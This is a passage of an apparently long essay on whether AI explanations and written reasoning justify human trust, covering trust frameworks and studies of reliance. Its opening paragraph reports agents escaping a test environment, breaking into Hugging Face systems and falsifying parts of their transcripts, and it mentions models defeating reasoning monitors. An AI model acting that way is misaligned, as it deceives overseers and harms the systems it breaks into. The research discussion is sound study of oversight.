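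A model's written reasoning can have practical value as evidence. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that its current system for monitoring written reasoning would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in. This is the company's estimate, since the system was not running at the time. Henry also cites a reason for caution. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the incident and found that the agents had looked for ways to falsify their own transcripts and had falsified parts of about 7% of those it checked.

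The less often a model mentions the causes that influenced it, the less a reader can conclude when it doesn't mention one. Suppose the colleague's note sways 20 of every 100 recommendations, and the model mentions the note in 70% of those 20 cases and never otherwise. The officer then sees 14 recommendations that mention the note, and knows that it swayed all of them. The note also swayed 6 of the 86 that don't mention it, so the chance of improper influence in those cases is 7% instead of 20%. That is useful to know but far from ruling out influence. If the model mentions the note in only 25% of the cases it sways, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet did with Anthropic's hints, the note swayed 15 of the 95 recommendations that don't mention it, or 16%, and the officer learns very little from the omission.

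The strongest reason to expect written reasoning to contain the real causes of a model's answer is that models need it for hard problems. A model can add two numbers without writing anything down, but it may need to write down intermediate results to use later in a long proof or a large program, and a monitor can read them. Consistent with this, Mowshowitz's *Gemini 4 Argon* says of Google's tests that the model can often defeat monitoring of its reasoning when it has a motive to, but that doing so hurts its performance on hard tasks.

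However, which problems are hard for models is changing. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. When a model learns to solve a problem this way, it can reach the answer without needing any reasoning it does write out.

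## How an explanation could justify trust

A faithful explanation, correctly understood, may raise or lower a person's trust in a system. Whether that change is justified depends on what caused it. In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2021) set out conditions for justified trust. They thought that researchers in explainable AI often cited trust as a reason for their work but seldom defined it.

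### Trust needs a risk

Jacovi and colleagues start from a sociological definition, in which person A trusts person B if A believes that B will act in A's best interest and accepts being vulnerable to what B does. People trust one another in order to anticipate what others will do, which makes it easier to work together. Jacovi and colleagues apply both ideas to AI, so trust in an AI requires a risk, and its purpose is to anticipate what the AI will do.

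A risk here is an unwelcome event that the system might cause but is not certain to cause. The person must see that the event is possible and would be unwelcome. The loan officer risks approving someone who later defaults, and the applicant risks being refused a loan they deserve or charged a higher interest rate on it. Jacovi and colleagues use the word "trust" for the applicant only when the applicant can choose whether to deal with the model. An applicant with nowhere else to borrow is exposed to the risk without having accepted it, and may not trust the model at all.

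Someone who already knows the answer, or loses nothing if the model is wrong, does not need to trust it. Asking people whether they trust a model on a trivial task therefore does not measure trust. Jacovi and colleagues looked at seven sets of language tasks that researchers commonly use to develop explanations. Only two or three involved work laborious enough for people to depend on a model and errors serious enough to matter. One was reading a clinical trial report to find out whether a treatment had worked.

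Distrust is more than a lack of trust. A person distrusts a system if they refuse to be vulnerable to it because they believe it may act against their interests, so an applicant who has never heard of the model neither trusts nor distrusts it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* lists the possibility of having neither attitude among the relatively uncontroversial points about distrust.

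### Trust in a contract

"I trust this system" is incomplete until the speaker says what they trust it to do. The psychologist Robert Hoffman was sure his word processor would handle simple documents and equally sure it would crash on long ones. Jacovi and colleagues call the expected behaviour a "contract" and hold that all trust in AI is trust that some contract will hold in some context.

They took the idea from the philosophers Katherine Hawley and Jonathan Tallant. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hawley holds that trusting someone to do something means believing that they have a commitment to do it and will do it, whatever their motive.

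The most familiar contract is that the model will be correct, but this can mean more than high average accuracy. In an invented example, a model predicts whether each of 200 loan applicants will repay and is correct for 100 of them, which is no better than tossing a coin. An explanation, checked against past loans, shows that the model relies on a pattern that holds for employees but is reversed for the self-employed. The model is correct for 80 of the 100 employees and 20 of the 100 self-employed applicants. Its accuracy hasn't changed, but a loan officer who knows this can follow its predictions for employees, reverse them for the self-employed, and be correct for 160 of the 200 applicants. Jacovi and colleagues use a similar case to argue that trust in a model's correctness depends on being able to tell where it is right from where it is wrong.

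Other contracts have little to do with accuracy. The European Commission's guidelines for trustworthy AI list seven requirements, including privacy, human oversight and non-discrimination, and Jacovi and colleagues suggest that each can be a basis for contracts. Each contract needs its own evidence. For example, an explanation showing that a loan model does not use race is no evidence that the bank keeps its customers' data safe.

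The loan officer and the refused applicant can also hold the same model to different contracts. Suppose 900 of 1,000 applicants would repay a loan, and the model approves 500 applicants, 10 of whom default. If the officer's contract is that no more than 3% of approved loans default, the model meets it with a rate of 2%. The applicant's contract is that people who would repay get a loan, which the model fails to meet for 410 of the 900, or about 46%. An explanation that the model rejects nearly everyone with a short job history could reasonably increase the officer's trust and reduce the applicant's.

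Jacovi and colleagues want developers to state which contracts their models can keep, so that users do not assume others. Stating them may not be enough, because people also trust others to do things those others never committed to doing. Andrew Kirton, a critic of Hawley's view, describes an enlisted sailor whose ship had sunk. The sailor trusted the rescuers to ignore their duty to save the officers first, and felt betrayed when they followed it. An applicant may likewise trust a bank's model to be merciful, even though no bank promised this.

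### Warranted trust and the polished interface

With contracts in place, the definitions are short. Let H be a person, M a model and C a contract.

- M is trustworthy to C if it is capable of maintaining C.
- H trusts M to C if H believes that M is trustworthy to C and accepts vulnerability to M's actions.
- H distrusts M to C if H believes that M is not trustworthy to C and therefore does not accept that vulnerability.
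- H's trust is warranted if M's trustworthiness causes it. H's distrust is warranted if M's lack of trustworthiness causes it.

"Causes" has the same meaning here as in causal attribution. It must be possible, at least in theory, to change M's capability and thereby change H's trust. Jacovi and colleagues turn this into a test:

1. Measure how much people trust the model.
2. Change how trustworthy it really is, for example by damaging it, improving it or replacing it with a source that is always right.
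3. Measure their trust again. The size of the change indicates how much of the trust was warranted.

Their main example is a model with a polished interface. Companies with large budgets tend to build both better models and better-looking screens, so an attractive screen often accompanies a good model without making it good. Suppose a loan officer rates their trust in such a model at 8 out of 10 because the screen looks professional. An engineer then secretly replaces the model with a much worse one but keeps the same screen. If the officer still rates it 8 after a month of bad predictions, the trust did not depend on what the model could do, so it was unwarranted. If the rating falls to 3, most of the trust depended on the model's ability.

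Oddly, this means the officer's trust was unwarranted even before the swap, when the model was good. Jacovi and colleagues accept this. The model would have worked well for the officer, but the officer was lucky, and would have kept trusting it if an update had made it worse. Philosophers often use "warranted" differently. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, trust is "well-grounded" if its target is trustworthy and "justified" if the person has good reasons for it. The officer's original trust would have been well-grounded but not justified.

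An explanation, like the polished screen, can increase trust whether or not the model works well. Some saliency maps hardly changed when Adebayo and colleagues replaced a network's learned parameters with random numbers. A doctor who trusts a network because such a map outlines a tumour would put just as much trust in a network that had learned nothing. A language model's fluent justification is no better a reason for trust if the model could have written one for any answer. An explanation can produce warranted trust only if it would have looked different to the person relying on it had the model been worse.

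Trust can pass this test and still be misplaced. Ferrario and Loi (2022), in *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI*, observe that a causal link does not justify any particular level of trust. An officer whose trust rating drops from 9 to 8 when the model's accuracy falls from 90% to 50% has responded to its capability but still trusts it far too much. The definition also doesn't require trust to change in the right direction. If a damaged model becomes more agreeable and its users trust it more, their trust meets the definition but should not count as warranted.

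People can also respond only to what they can see. A bank learns whether the applicants it approved repay their loans, but usually not whether those it refused would have repaid. If the model began refusing more good borrowers, the loan officer's trust might not change, because the officer would have no evidence of the errors. Experiments that vary a system's accuracy can avoid this problem by showing people the right answers.

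### Trust from reasoning and trust from results

Jacovi and colleagues describe two ways a trustworthy model can gain warranted trust, intrinsic and extrinsic. Intrinsic trust comes from the model's reasoning. The user must understand how the model actually reached its output, and that process must match the user's prior view of good reasoning. Jacovi and colleagues compare this to trusting a doctor who cites studies for a claim. The patient does not have to understand the studies, as long as they are respectable and support the claim.

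A prior view can be modest. Someone may know only that the number of commas in a text should not affect the decision, and an explanation showing that it doesn't can raise their trust a little. But the explanation must address a view the person holds. If an applicant's only firm opinion is that postcodes should not count, a detailed and accurate diagram does not help them unless it shows whether the model uses postcodes.

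A simple model therefore does not automatically earn intrinsic trust. For example, a decision tree might choose a drug dose from three blood measurements. Anyone who can read can trace the path from a patient's results to the dose. But a person with no medical training cannot tell whether the tree uses the right measurements or sensible thresholds, so they have no grounds for trusting it even though they understand the model completely. A pharmacist could spot a dangerous threshold at once.

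The refused applicant falls between the layperson and the pharmacist. They can probably judge whether race or postcode should have counted, but they are unlikely to know how strongly twelve months in a job predicts default. The loan officer may know this from experience, but experience can mislead. An officer who wrongly believes that self-employed people are bad borrowers will be reassured to see that the model penalises them. Jacovi and colleagues partly guard against this by counting a prior view as relevant only if it helps to uphold the contract, but the officer cannot tell by introspection which of their views meet that condition.

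Good reasoning can also look wrong. A teacher who expected Claude 3.5 Haiku to carry the one when adding 36 and 59 might trust it less after learning that it used two parallel routes instead, even though its answer was correct. If the method works reliably, this distrust is unwarranted, because it comes from the method being unfamiliar and not from the model being less capable.

Extrinsic trust comes from the model's results, as when a patient trusts a doctor with a long record of correct diagnoses. It requires a trustworthy model and also a trustworthy evaluation, ideally one that a model could pass only if it was capable of keeping the contract. Jacovi and colleagues name three sources of such evidence:

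- An expert examines the model and vouches for it. Whether to believe the expert is then a matter of trust between people.
- The model builds up a record in real use. These cases are realistic, but nobody controls which ones turn up, so some contracts may never face a test.
- Developers run it on a test set, a collection of cases with known answers. They can choose the cases to suit a contract, for example by comparing the model's accuracy on two large groups of people of different races.

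Records and test sets must represent the cases that matter, conditions must not have changed much since the data were collected, and the measure of success must match the contract. The last requirement is difficult to meet even for a contract as simple as "be fair", because fairness has several mathematical definitions and no model can satisfy all of them at once.

The pharmacist can use both kinds of evidence about the dosing tree, while the layperson has only the extrinsic kind. Explanation produces intrinsic trust only in users who already know something about how the decision should be made, and many people affected by AI decisions do not. This is hard to reconcile with Jacovi and colleagues' conclusion that explanation seems uniquely suited to producing intrinsic trust in general users.

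### What explanations should aim for

Researchers commonly say that explainable AI should increase users' trust. Jacovi and colleagues propose instead that explanations should make a system more trustworthy, increase trust in a trustworthy system, or increase distrust in an untrustworthy one. They tie each aim to a stated contract and require the resulting trust or distrust to be warranted.

On this view, LIME's explanation of the atheism classifier succeeded because it gave people good reason to distrust the classifier on posts from elsewhere. Distrust also lets people use a flawed system safely. An officer who distrusts a loan model's estimates only for the self-employed can still use it for employees. A completely trustworthy system may be too hard to build, and Jacovi and colleagues think warranted distrust makes an imperfect one useful.

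### Trust as a readiness to stop checking

Ferrario and Loi accept much of this but think it leaves out what people do when they trust. They adopt the view that trusting someone means relying on them with little or no monitoring. A manager who reads every email an employee sends may rely on the employee but does not trust them. The philosopher Onora O'Neill similarly warned in 2002 that ever tighter controls on institutions could damage the public trust they were supposed to restore.

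Monitoring and belief can come apart, which Ferrario and Loi illustrate with four physicians who use the same medical AI.

| | Checks the AI little | Checks the AI closely |
|---|---|---|
| Has good grounds for believing it trustworthy | A trained physician who has learned its error patterns | A careful physician who thinks it works well only under supervision |
| Lacks good grounds | An enthusiast who liked the interface or heard colleagues praise it | A newcomer who has never used it |

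In the kind of trust that Ferrario and Loi regard as ideal, a user checks an AI less because they justifiably believe it is trustworthy, and the AI's trustworthiness causes that belief. Only the trained physician has this kind of trust. Skipping the checks because a supervisor forbids them, or because there is no time, does not count. Explanations therefore foster trust only if they justify the belief that the AI is trustworthy and that belief leads the user to monitor it less.

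Ferrario and Loi then argue that explanations are unlikely to justify trust. Developers can measure an AI's reliability without explaining it. An opaque model that has succeeded on many varied cases deserves more trust than an explainable one that has passed a few narrow tests. Explanations may help engineers find faults to fix, but the improved model's reliability is what then justifies trust. A physician who studies an explanation to decide whether an output is wrong is monitoring the AI rather than trusting it.

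The argument depends heavily on how trust is defined. If trust means not checking, a tool for checking cannot add to it while someone is using that tool. But checking a model now could justify checking it less later. Ferrario and Loi reply that any gain in reliability needs independent testing, so the explanation's contribution is "indirect and inessential". They would have a point about the model that was right for 80% of employees and 20% of the self-employed, since anyone could find that pattern by splitting the test results by type of employment. But someone has to think of that split, and an explanation may suggest it. The trained physician in their own example learned the AI's error patterns partly by discussing its internal logic in depth with its engineers, which seems very similar to receiving an explanation.

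Ferrario and Loi see a better role for explanations when the object of trust is the AI together with its user. They argue that the public can trust AI only if it can trust users not to trust AI fully. Suppose a dermatologist and an AI disagree about a skin lesion. The AI is more accurate on average than doctors with similar experience, so the dermatologist hesitates to overrule it. An explanation then shows that the AI relied mostly on pixels far from the lesion, and the dermatologist overrules it, probably rightly. The explanation has made the pair more reliable, though not the AI itself, so the patient has more reason to trust the pair. In the loan case, the pair is the officer and the model, and the applicant has to trust them.

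This half of their account is more convincing, and it also explains the coin-toss case, where the explanation improved the officer's decisions without improving the model. But it assumes that explanations help users catch more errors than they cause. A misleading map could also lead the dermatologist to overrule a correct diagnosis. Ferrario and Loi say they argue from first principles and that experiments must settle the matter.

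### Can anyone trust a machine?

Some philosophers think that all these definitions rest on a mistake, because people can rely on machines but cannot trust them. Hatherley (2020), in *Limits of trust in medical AI*, illustrates the difference with two cases. A thief who has watched a homeowner leave at nine every Monday relies on her to do so again so that he can burgle the house, but he does not trust her. A man in severe pain who goes to the doctor who has looked after him for 15 years both relies on the doctor and trusts them.

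Influential accounts of trust require a belief that the other person cares about the one trusting or owes them something, and the thief has no such belief. The philosopher Annette Baier connected this with the way people feel betrayed when a friend breaks a promise but only disappointed when an alarm clock breaks. Hatherley argues that an AI system cannot act out of goodwill, because it has no motives, and cannot bear obligations. If it misses a diagnosis and the patient dies, people will blame the designers, the clinician or the hospital rather than the system.

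*In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) argues that AI can meet the conditions for trust only if trust is just a rational prediction of behaviour, which Ryan regards as reliance rather than trust. The paper also warns that calling an AI system trustworthy makes it easier for companies to shift responsibility onto it. If a self-driving car crashes because of a fault in its decision-making, the manufacturer should not be able to use the car's autonomy as an excuse.

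*Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI* (Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues, 2023) breaks the objection to calling AI trustworthy into two premises: an entity is trustworthy only if it has the right motives, goodwill or moral obligations, and AI systems have none of these. The conclusion is that neither "trustworthy" nor "untrustworthy" applies to AI, just as colour words don't apply to numbers.

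Most replies attack the first premise. Ferrario and Loi treat trust as reliance without monitoring, which does not require motives, because a person can stop monitoring a machine as easily as a colleague. Zanotti and colleagues doubt that unmonitored reliance differs enough from ordinary reliance to need a separate name. They propose that trust in people and trust in AI are separate notions with a common core. Both involve vulnerability and require reliability plus something more, which for AI includes fairness, transparency and respect for human autonomy. Their example is skin-cancer detectors that match specialists in tests but do significantly worse on dark skin. This does not settle whether trust requires more than reliability, because anyone who treats equal accuracy across skin tones as a contract the detector must meet can describe the failure as unreliability. Zanotti and colleagues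 also mention opacity and unclear responsibility, which are harder to describe as unreliability.

*Intentional machines*, a defence of trust in medical AI, challenges the second premise by arguing that AI systems have intentions, which come from people through the technology. A critic could answer that those intentions still belong to the people.

Jacovi and colleagues agree that AI has no real intentions. They speak of trust because people attribute intentions to it anyway, and can feel betrayed by it as they would not by a broken stool. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) cites some evidence for this, a study whose participants found it natural to say "I trust the AI" but not "I trust the moon". Everett and colleagues point out that whether people treat AI as something to trust is a separate question from whether they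 are right to, and Ryan would call such trust misplaced.

The dispute matters less to the value of explanations than its tone suggests. Someone convinced by Hatherley can replace "trust" with "confidence in relying on" throughout the definitions above, and swapping the model behind the polished interface will be just as informative. The point about responsibility also still holds. A model that can keep a contract has no obligation to anyone to do so, and Jacovi and colleagues say that the term "contract" implies an obligation on the developer. An applicant whom the model wrongly refuses has a complaint against the bank, and can use an explanation to pursue it without trusting the model.

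## Whether explanations make people trust AI more

To find out whether explanations raise trust, researchers mostly ask people. Of the 90 studies that Atf and Lewis combined, 60 measured trust with surveys and questionnaires, and the other 30 used methods such as interviews and observation.

In a typical questionnaire, people rate how much they agree with several statements, often from 1 to 7, and the researcher averages the ratings. Some questionnaires separate cognitive trust, the belief that a system is reliable and competent, from affective trust, which is closer to a feeling of comfort. An average of 5 shows how much trust people report, but not whether they would act on the system's output or whether the system deserves that much trust. People also often have nothing at stake when they answer, although trust as defined in the previous section requires a risk.

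### What the questionnaires pick up

In *Perceived System Predictability*, Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026) developed a questionnaire on how predictable a system feels to its users. They began with 60 candidate statements, which six experts reviewed. Crowdworkers then paraphrased the statements and explained their ratings. Some who said they were neutral had chosen 5 on a scale whose midpoint is 4, so the researchers labelled every point. After a test with 200 people, they kept six statements, including "I can tell the reasons for the system's decisions." Most studies of explanations use questions that nobody has checked in this way.

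Schuff and colleagues then tried the questionnaire on another 200 people, using a simple program that sorts restaurant reviews into positive and negative. The program adds up a fixed score for each word, so it makes systematic mistakes, such as reading "Wasn't good..." as positive. Participants saw 20 decisions, and some participants also saw how much each word had counted, either as a heatmap over the text or as a bar chart. All participants then predicted the program's decisions on new sentences and filled in questionnaires on predictability and trust.

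How well people thought they could predict the program was almost unrelated to how well they could, with a correlation of 0.05, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The two were modestly related, though, in a statistical model that held trust and several other factors constant. When the researchers made the program erratic by adding random noise to its word scores, people predicted it less accurately but did not rate it significantly less predictable.

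The heatmap and the bar chart showed the same numbers, and neither improved people's predictions. Yet compared with people who saw bar charts, those who saw heatmaps rated the program as more predictable and trusted it less. The researchers held trust constant when they compared predictability, and vice versa, so both results could mean that heatmap users rated predictability high relative to trust. A researcher who had used only one of the questionnaires could have reported that heatmaps help or that they harm, depending on which one.

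In the same study, people who reported more trust were worse at predicting what the program would do. Adding noise to the program did not significantly change how much people trusted it. This comparison resembles the test of warranted trust in which an engineer secretly makes a system worse and checks whether trust falls. It is a weak version because only 25 people used each noisy program, and the original program was already wrong in half of the examples participants saw.

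### Few papers test explanations on people

Many researchers never test their explanations on users. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found 18,254 papers on explainable AI, of which 253 had a phrase such as "user evaluation" or "human feedback" in the title or abstract. They read those 253 and found that 128, or 0.7% of all the papers, had tested an explanation on people.

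The true share is probably much higher. Suh and colleagues did not read the other 18,001 papers, and their search phrases did not include "user study", a common name for this kind of test. They reply that even if the search missed nine out of ten such papers, the share would be only 7%. Researchers who classified smaller sets of papers found higher shares. Moshkovitz and colleagues, for example, counted 11%, and Suh and colleagues cite a survey of 300 papers in which one in five involved users. By any of these counts, most papers that offer an explanation contain no evidence that it helped anyone understand.

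The tests are often poor. Thirteen of the 128 papers omit the number of participants, and some relied on two or three experts. Many simply asked participants whether they thought the method was explainable, yes or no. Others asked them to choose between the new explanation and an obviously worse one, such as one with grammatical errors. Preferring the grammatical explanation does not show that participants understand the model or have any reason to trust it.

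### A weak link on average

Atf and Lewis started with 1,305 search results on explainability and trust and kept 90 studies that reported enough statistics to combine. The average correlation was 0.196, with a 95% interval from 0.174 to 0.218. They call this moderate in the abstract, but on the scale they give later in the paper, correlations from 0.1 to 0.3 are weak. Squaring the correlation gives about 0.04, so differences in explainability account for roughly 4% of the variation in trust.

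The narrow interval shows how precisely the review estimates the average, not what a developer should expect from the next system. About 78% of the variation between the studies' results reflects real differences between them rather than chance. Atf and Lewis estimate the variance of the true correlations at 0.009, which is a standard deviation of about 0.095. If those correlations follow a bell curve, 95% of them lie between

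0.196 − 1.96 × 0.095 ≈ 0.01 and 0.196 + 1.96 × 0.095 ≈ 0.38

In some settings, then, explainability has practically no relation to trust, and in others the relation really is moderate.

Explainability and trust may be correlated because receiving an explanation makes people trust a system more, or because people who find a system explainable also tend to trust it. *Explanation matters* separates these possibilities with a randomised trial in which participants compared signatures to detect forgeries. Giving people explanations had only a small effect on how explainable they found the system, but perceived explainability was strongly related to trust.

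Suppose, with invented figures, that an explanation raises perceived explainability by 0.2 points, and that each extra point goes with 0.6 points more trust. The explanation would then raise trust by only 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 points, although a survey would show a strong link between perceived explainability and trust. Even 0.12 may be too high, because the researchers could randomly assign who received an explanation but not who found the system explainable. They also found that perceived explainability was related to hedonic factors, meaning how pleasant the system was to use, so people who enjoyed using it may have rated it highly on everything.

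In *The effects of explainability and causability on perception, trust, and acceptance*, Shin (2021) studied services that recommend news articles. Explanations of why the service recommended an article generated trust, while what Shin calls "causability", the extent to which people can understand the causes an explanation gives, gave them emotional confidence. Shin treats causability as a precondition for explainability, which makes sense, because a list of numbers doesn't explain a recommendation to a reader who can't understand them.

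But users would find "Recommended because you read three articles about football" just as easy to understand if the real reason were a sponsor's payment, so their confidence isn't evidence that the explanation is faithful.

### Clinicians

Hopes for explainable AI in medicine rest mostly on experts, who know enough to judge a model's explanations. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI*, a 2024 review by Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues, found only ten studies that had measured how explanations affect practising clinicians' trust. In five of them, explanations increased trust. In two, explanations could increase or reduce it, depending on how complex and coherent they were. The other three found no effect or reached no clear conclusion.

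That tally makes the evidence look better than it is. Three of the five positive studies relied on clinicians' own views of what explanations do for them. In one, 70% of the pathologists and other specialists agreed that the explanations increased their trust. People are often wrong about what influenced them, so a fairer test compares ratings from clinicians who received explanations with ratings from those who did not. Of the other two studies, one had ten participants and the other did not clearly report how many it had.

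Gaube and colleagues had 223 physicians look at X-rays with and without annotations explaining the AI's advice. The annotations had little or no effect on trust, but they are only one kind of explanation, so the result does not settle whether explanations increase trust. The other two studies without a positive result included only 13 radiologists and two physicians, respectively. Rosenbacke and colleagues rate the risk of bias in all ten studies as moderate or higher.

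Naiseh and colleagues' interviews with physicians and pharmacists suggest why an explanation may have no effect on trust. Some clinicians skipped the explanations because they found them uninteresting, slow to read or redundant, so the content cannot have affected their trust. Others misunderstood the explanations, or read them only to confirm what they already thought, in which case the explanation can only strengthen that opinion. When the same team studied 41 practitioners, several said they would be reluctant to use the tool because understanding some of its decisions took so much effort.

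### Delivery riders with a fine

Effort may be an even bigger problem for people who read explanations in traffic. *Demystifying AI for the Workforce* (Yang, Lu and Cooke, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,107 gig workers. They came from a large food delivery platform in China, according to the researchers' own summary, *When AI Becomes Your Boss* (Journal of Management Studies). In the scenario described by the South Korean newspaper Dong-A Ilbo, an AI system fines a rider for a late delivery and explains why.

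The explanations differed in two ways. A factual explanation gave the reason for the fine, a delivery that was three minutes late, while a counterfactual one added that the rider could have avoided the fine by accepting only orders they could complete on time. A local explanation gave the details of this delivery, which was 3 minutes and 15 seconds late, while a global one gave the general rule that late deliveries lead to fines. Riders accepted the decision more readily when the explanation was counterfactual rather than factual, and when it was local rather than global, but combining counterfactual and local explanations reduced the benefit.

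It is less clear how much the combination reduced the benefit. Yang and colleagues write in their abstract that it reduces "these positive effects", which could describe two different results. The acceptance ratings below are invented.

| Explanation | If the benefits add up less than fully | If the combination backfires |
|---|---|---|
| Factual and global | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Factual and local | 3.6 | 3.6 |
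| Counterfactual and global | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Counterfactual and local | 3.8 | 3.2 |

If the two benefits did not interfere with each other, the last row would be 4.2. In the first column, combining both kinds is still the best choice. In the second, the platform should use only one kind. The public accounts support the second column, since Macquarie University's *TMI AI* (2026) reports that acceptance drops when workers receive both kinds at once.

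The researchers attribute the drop to mental overload, because a rider has to take in detailed figures while imagining a different course of events. Another possibility is that the combination sounds like a reprimand. "You were 3 minutes and 15 seconds late, and you should not have taken the order" is a more specific criticism than either half alone. Dong-A Ilbo reports that riders found such explanations confusing or saw them as needless interference. Overload would explain the confusion, but the sense of interference fits a reprimand at least as well.

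All four groups received an explanation, so the experiment shows which kinds riders accept more readily, but not whether having an explanation makes them accept a fine more readily. It also doesn't show whether they should accept the fine. If the restaurant had taken ten minutes too long to hand over the food, the rider would have good reason to object, and an explanation that made the fine more acceptable would work against the rider's interests.

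To avoid overloading riders, the researchers' summary recommends telling them to accept the next two orders within 30 seconds if they want a better rating. Riders can easily act on this message, but it does not explain what caused the low rating. They have to trust the platform that slow acceptance contributed to it.

### An unfavourable court ruling

The clearest rise in reported trust comes from an experiment with 859 UK adults, described in UCD Smurfit School's press release *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*. Participants imagined receiving an unfavourable decision from a court that had used AI. Some read an explanation of how the AI worked, others read how it had reached its recommendation, and the rest received no explanation.

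On a scale from 1 to 7, participants' confidence that the process was reliable was 2.82 without an explanation and 4.22 with one. Their emotional trust was 2.72 without an explanation and 3.60 with one. Their intention to appeal was 5.26 without an explanation, 4.46 among those who read how the AI worked, and 4.33 among those who read how it had reached its recommendation.

A gain of 1.4 points is large by the standards of this research, but the middle of the scale is 4, so the explanations took people from distrusting the process to being roughly neutral about it. Even with an explanation, participants were slightly more inclined to appeal than not.

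The experiment did not test whether the decisions deserved acceptance, and participants had no case file or other way to tell a sound ruling from a mistaken one. That difference would matter a great deal in a real court, because litigants use appeals to get mistakes corrected. Suppose 1,000 people lose such cases and 100 of the rulings are wrong. Without explanations, 60% of the losers appeal, and with explanations 45% do. If the drop is the same for right and wrong rulings, the court avoids 135 appeals against sound rulings, but 15 more people who should have won never challenge the decision. A good explanation would reduce appeals against sound rulings and increase appeals against mistaken ones by helping people see the mistake.

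*Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* distinguishes two reasons for letting litigants contest a decision. Contesting it can correct errors, and it also respects their dignity, whether or not the court made an error. An explanation can serve the second purpose while undermining the first, if litigants feel respected by the court and therefore let a wrong decision stand.

All the participants had lost their imaginary case, so the study cannot show how much the result affected their trust. Other research suggests it can matter a lot. In *AI-Based Decision Making*, Esch, Fares and colleagues studied how 329 people reacted when a university allocated course topics to them. The process was the same for everyone, but some people believed an AI had chosen their topic and others believed a lecturer had. Their view of the decision depended on whether they liked their topic, not on who had supposedly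 chosen it. Similarly, if a bank asked all its applicants whether they trusted its model, their answers might mainly reflect whether they had got a loan.

### Which routes to trust need a true causal account

Explanations could raise trust in several ways, and only some of them require the explanation to name the real causes of the decision.

Explainable AI was meant to let people base their trust on understanding, by judging a system by its reasoning. This cannot work properly without a true causal account, because people would otherwise be judging a process that never took place. There is little evidence that people's reported trust comes from understanding. In the restaurant review study, trust correlated at 0.35 with how understandable people found the program and at 0.45 with how predictable they found it. Both are feelings, and how predictable people found the program had almost no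 relation to their actual predictions.

People need to know only some of a decision's causes to see it as fair. An applicant may want to know whether the bank applied the same rules to everyone and whether race counted, but not care how much weight the model gave to debts. If the bank's answers are false, the applicant's sense of fairness is mistaken. But people can also see a decision as fair without learning any of its causes. *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, by Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, reports experiments in which people considered AI judges less fair than human ones. Making the AI's decisions more interpretable narrowed the gap, and so did giving litigants a hearing, which takes place before there is any decision to explain.

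Respect does not depend on the causes. UCD Smurfit School reports that feeling respected accounted for 61% to 72% of the relationship between explanations and trust in the court study. These figures need some caution because the same people rated both respect and trust, and those who felt better about the whole experience may have rated both higher. If the figures are roughly right, most of the gain in trust came from the court taking the trouble to explain, and a courteous but inaccurate explanation might have raised trust nearly as much.

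An explanation can also make a system seem competent, like the polished interface in the earlier example, whether or not its reasons are accurate. Naiseh and colleagues' work with 41 practitioners suggests that perceived competence is separate from understanding. The practitioners found counterfactuals and examples easier to understand than other explanations, but did not consider the system more technically competent when given them.

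People can trust a tool for reasons unrelated to explanations. Atf and Lewis describe a project in Vienna in which residents helped design a tool that showed their personal carbon footprint. The residents appreciated the detailed explanation of how the tool calculated its figures, but this had little influence on their trust. They trusted the tool mainly because researchers, rather than a for-profit company, had built it.

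The court study compared giving an explanation with giving none, so it cannot show how much naming the true causes contributed to trust. A third group could test this by receiving an equally long and courteous explanation that named the wrong causes. If a bank ran this test on refused applicants, and trust rose by 1.4 points with the true explanation and 1.2 with the false one, only 0.2 points of the gain would depend on the causes being right. A bank that only wanted higher trust ratings would then have little reason to look for the true causes.

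## Whether explanations help people tell right answers from wrong ones

A bank that wants better lending decisions needs to know how its loan officers use explanations, which trust ratings cannot show. Researchers can test this by giving people tasks with known answers, showing them an AI's answer with or without an explanation, and recording what they choose.

### Two rates behind one accuracy figure

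Counting how often people go along with the AI is not enough, because the count mixes good decisions with bad ones. Two rates separate them:

- Agreement when the AI is right is the share of its correct answers that people adopt.
- Recovery when the AI is wrong is the share of its mistakes that people reject and replace with the correct answer.

Appropriate reliance requires high rates of both agreement, which means accepting the model's right answers, and recovery, which means reaching the right answer when the model is wrong. An officer who approves every recommendation has perfect agreement and no recovery. Recovery also depends on the task. Rejecting a wrong answer to a yes-or-no question leaves only the right one, but someone who rejects a wrong answer to a puzzle with eight options can still choose another wrong one.

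If the AI is right in a share p of cases, a is agreement and r is recovery, then

accuracy = p × a + (1 − p) × r

Take an invented case of 100 loan files with yes-or-no decisions, where the model is right on 80.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Officer follows the model when it is right | 64 of 80 | 68 of 80 |
| Officer overrules the model when it is wrong | 12 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
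| Officer agrees with the model overall | 72 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| Correct decisions | 76 | 76 |

The explanations made the officer agree with the model more often, which corrected four decisions but introduced four new mistakes, so the total number of correct decisions stayed the same. The officer would have got 80 right by copying the model every time.

Accuracy can also rise when nobody has become better at spotting errors. If an explanation makes people d points more likely to accept any answer, right or wrong, their accuracy on yes-or-no questions changes by

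p × d − (1 − p) × d = (2p − 1) × d

When people accept 10 percentage points more of a model's answers, right and wrong alike, their accuracy rises by 6 points if the model is right 80% of the time, but doesn't change if it is right half the time. Researchers therefore often use an AI that is right only 50% or 60% of the time, although few people would choose to work with one that inaccurate.

Experiments that report both rates are fairly rare. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) screened 729 search results and kept 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance objectively. They excluded studies that reported only accuracy, agreement or how often people switched answers. In most of the 22, people answered first, then saw the AI's answer and could change their own. This distinguishes a loan officer who refused a loan because of the model from one who would have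 refused it anyway. Nearly all the studies used novices, so they provide little evidence about experienced loan officers or doctors.

### A small average gain

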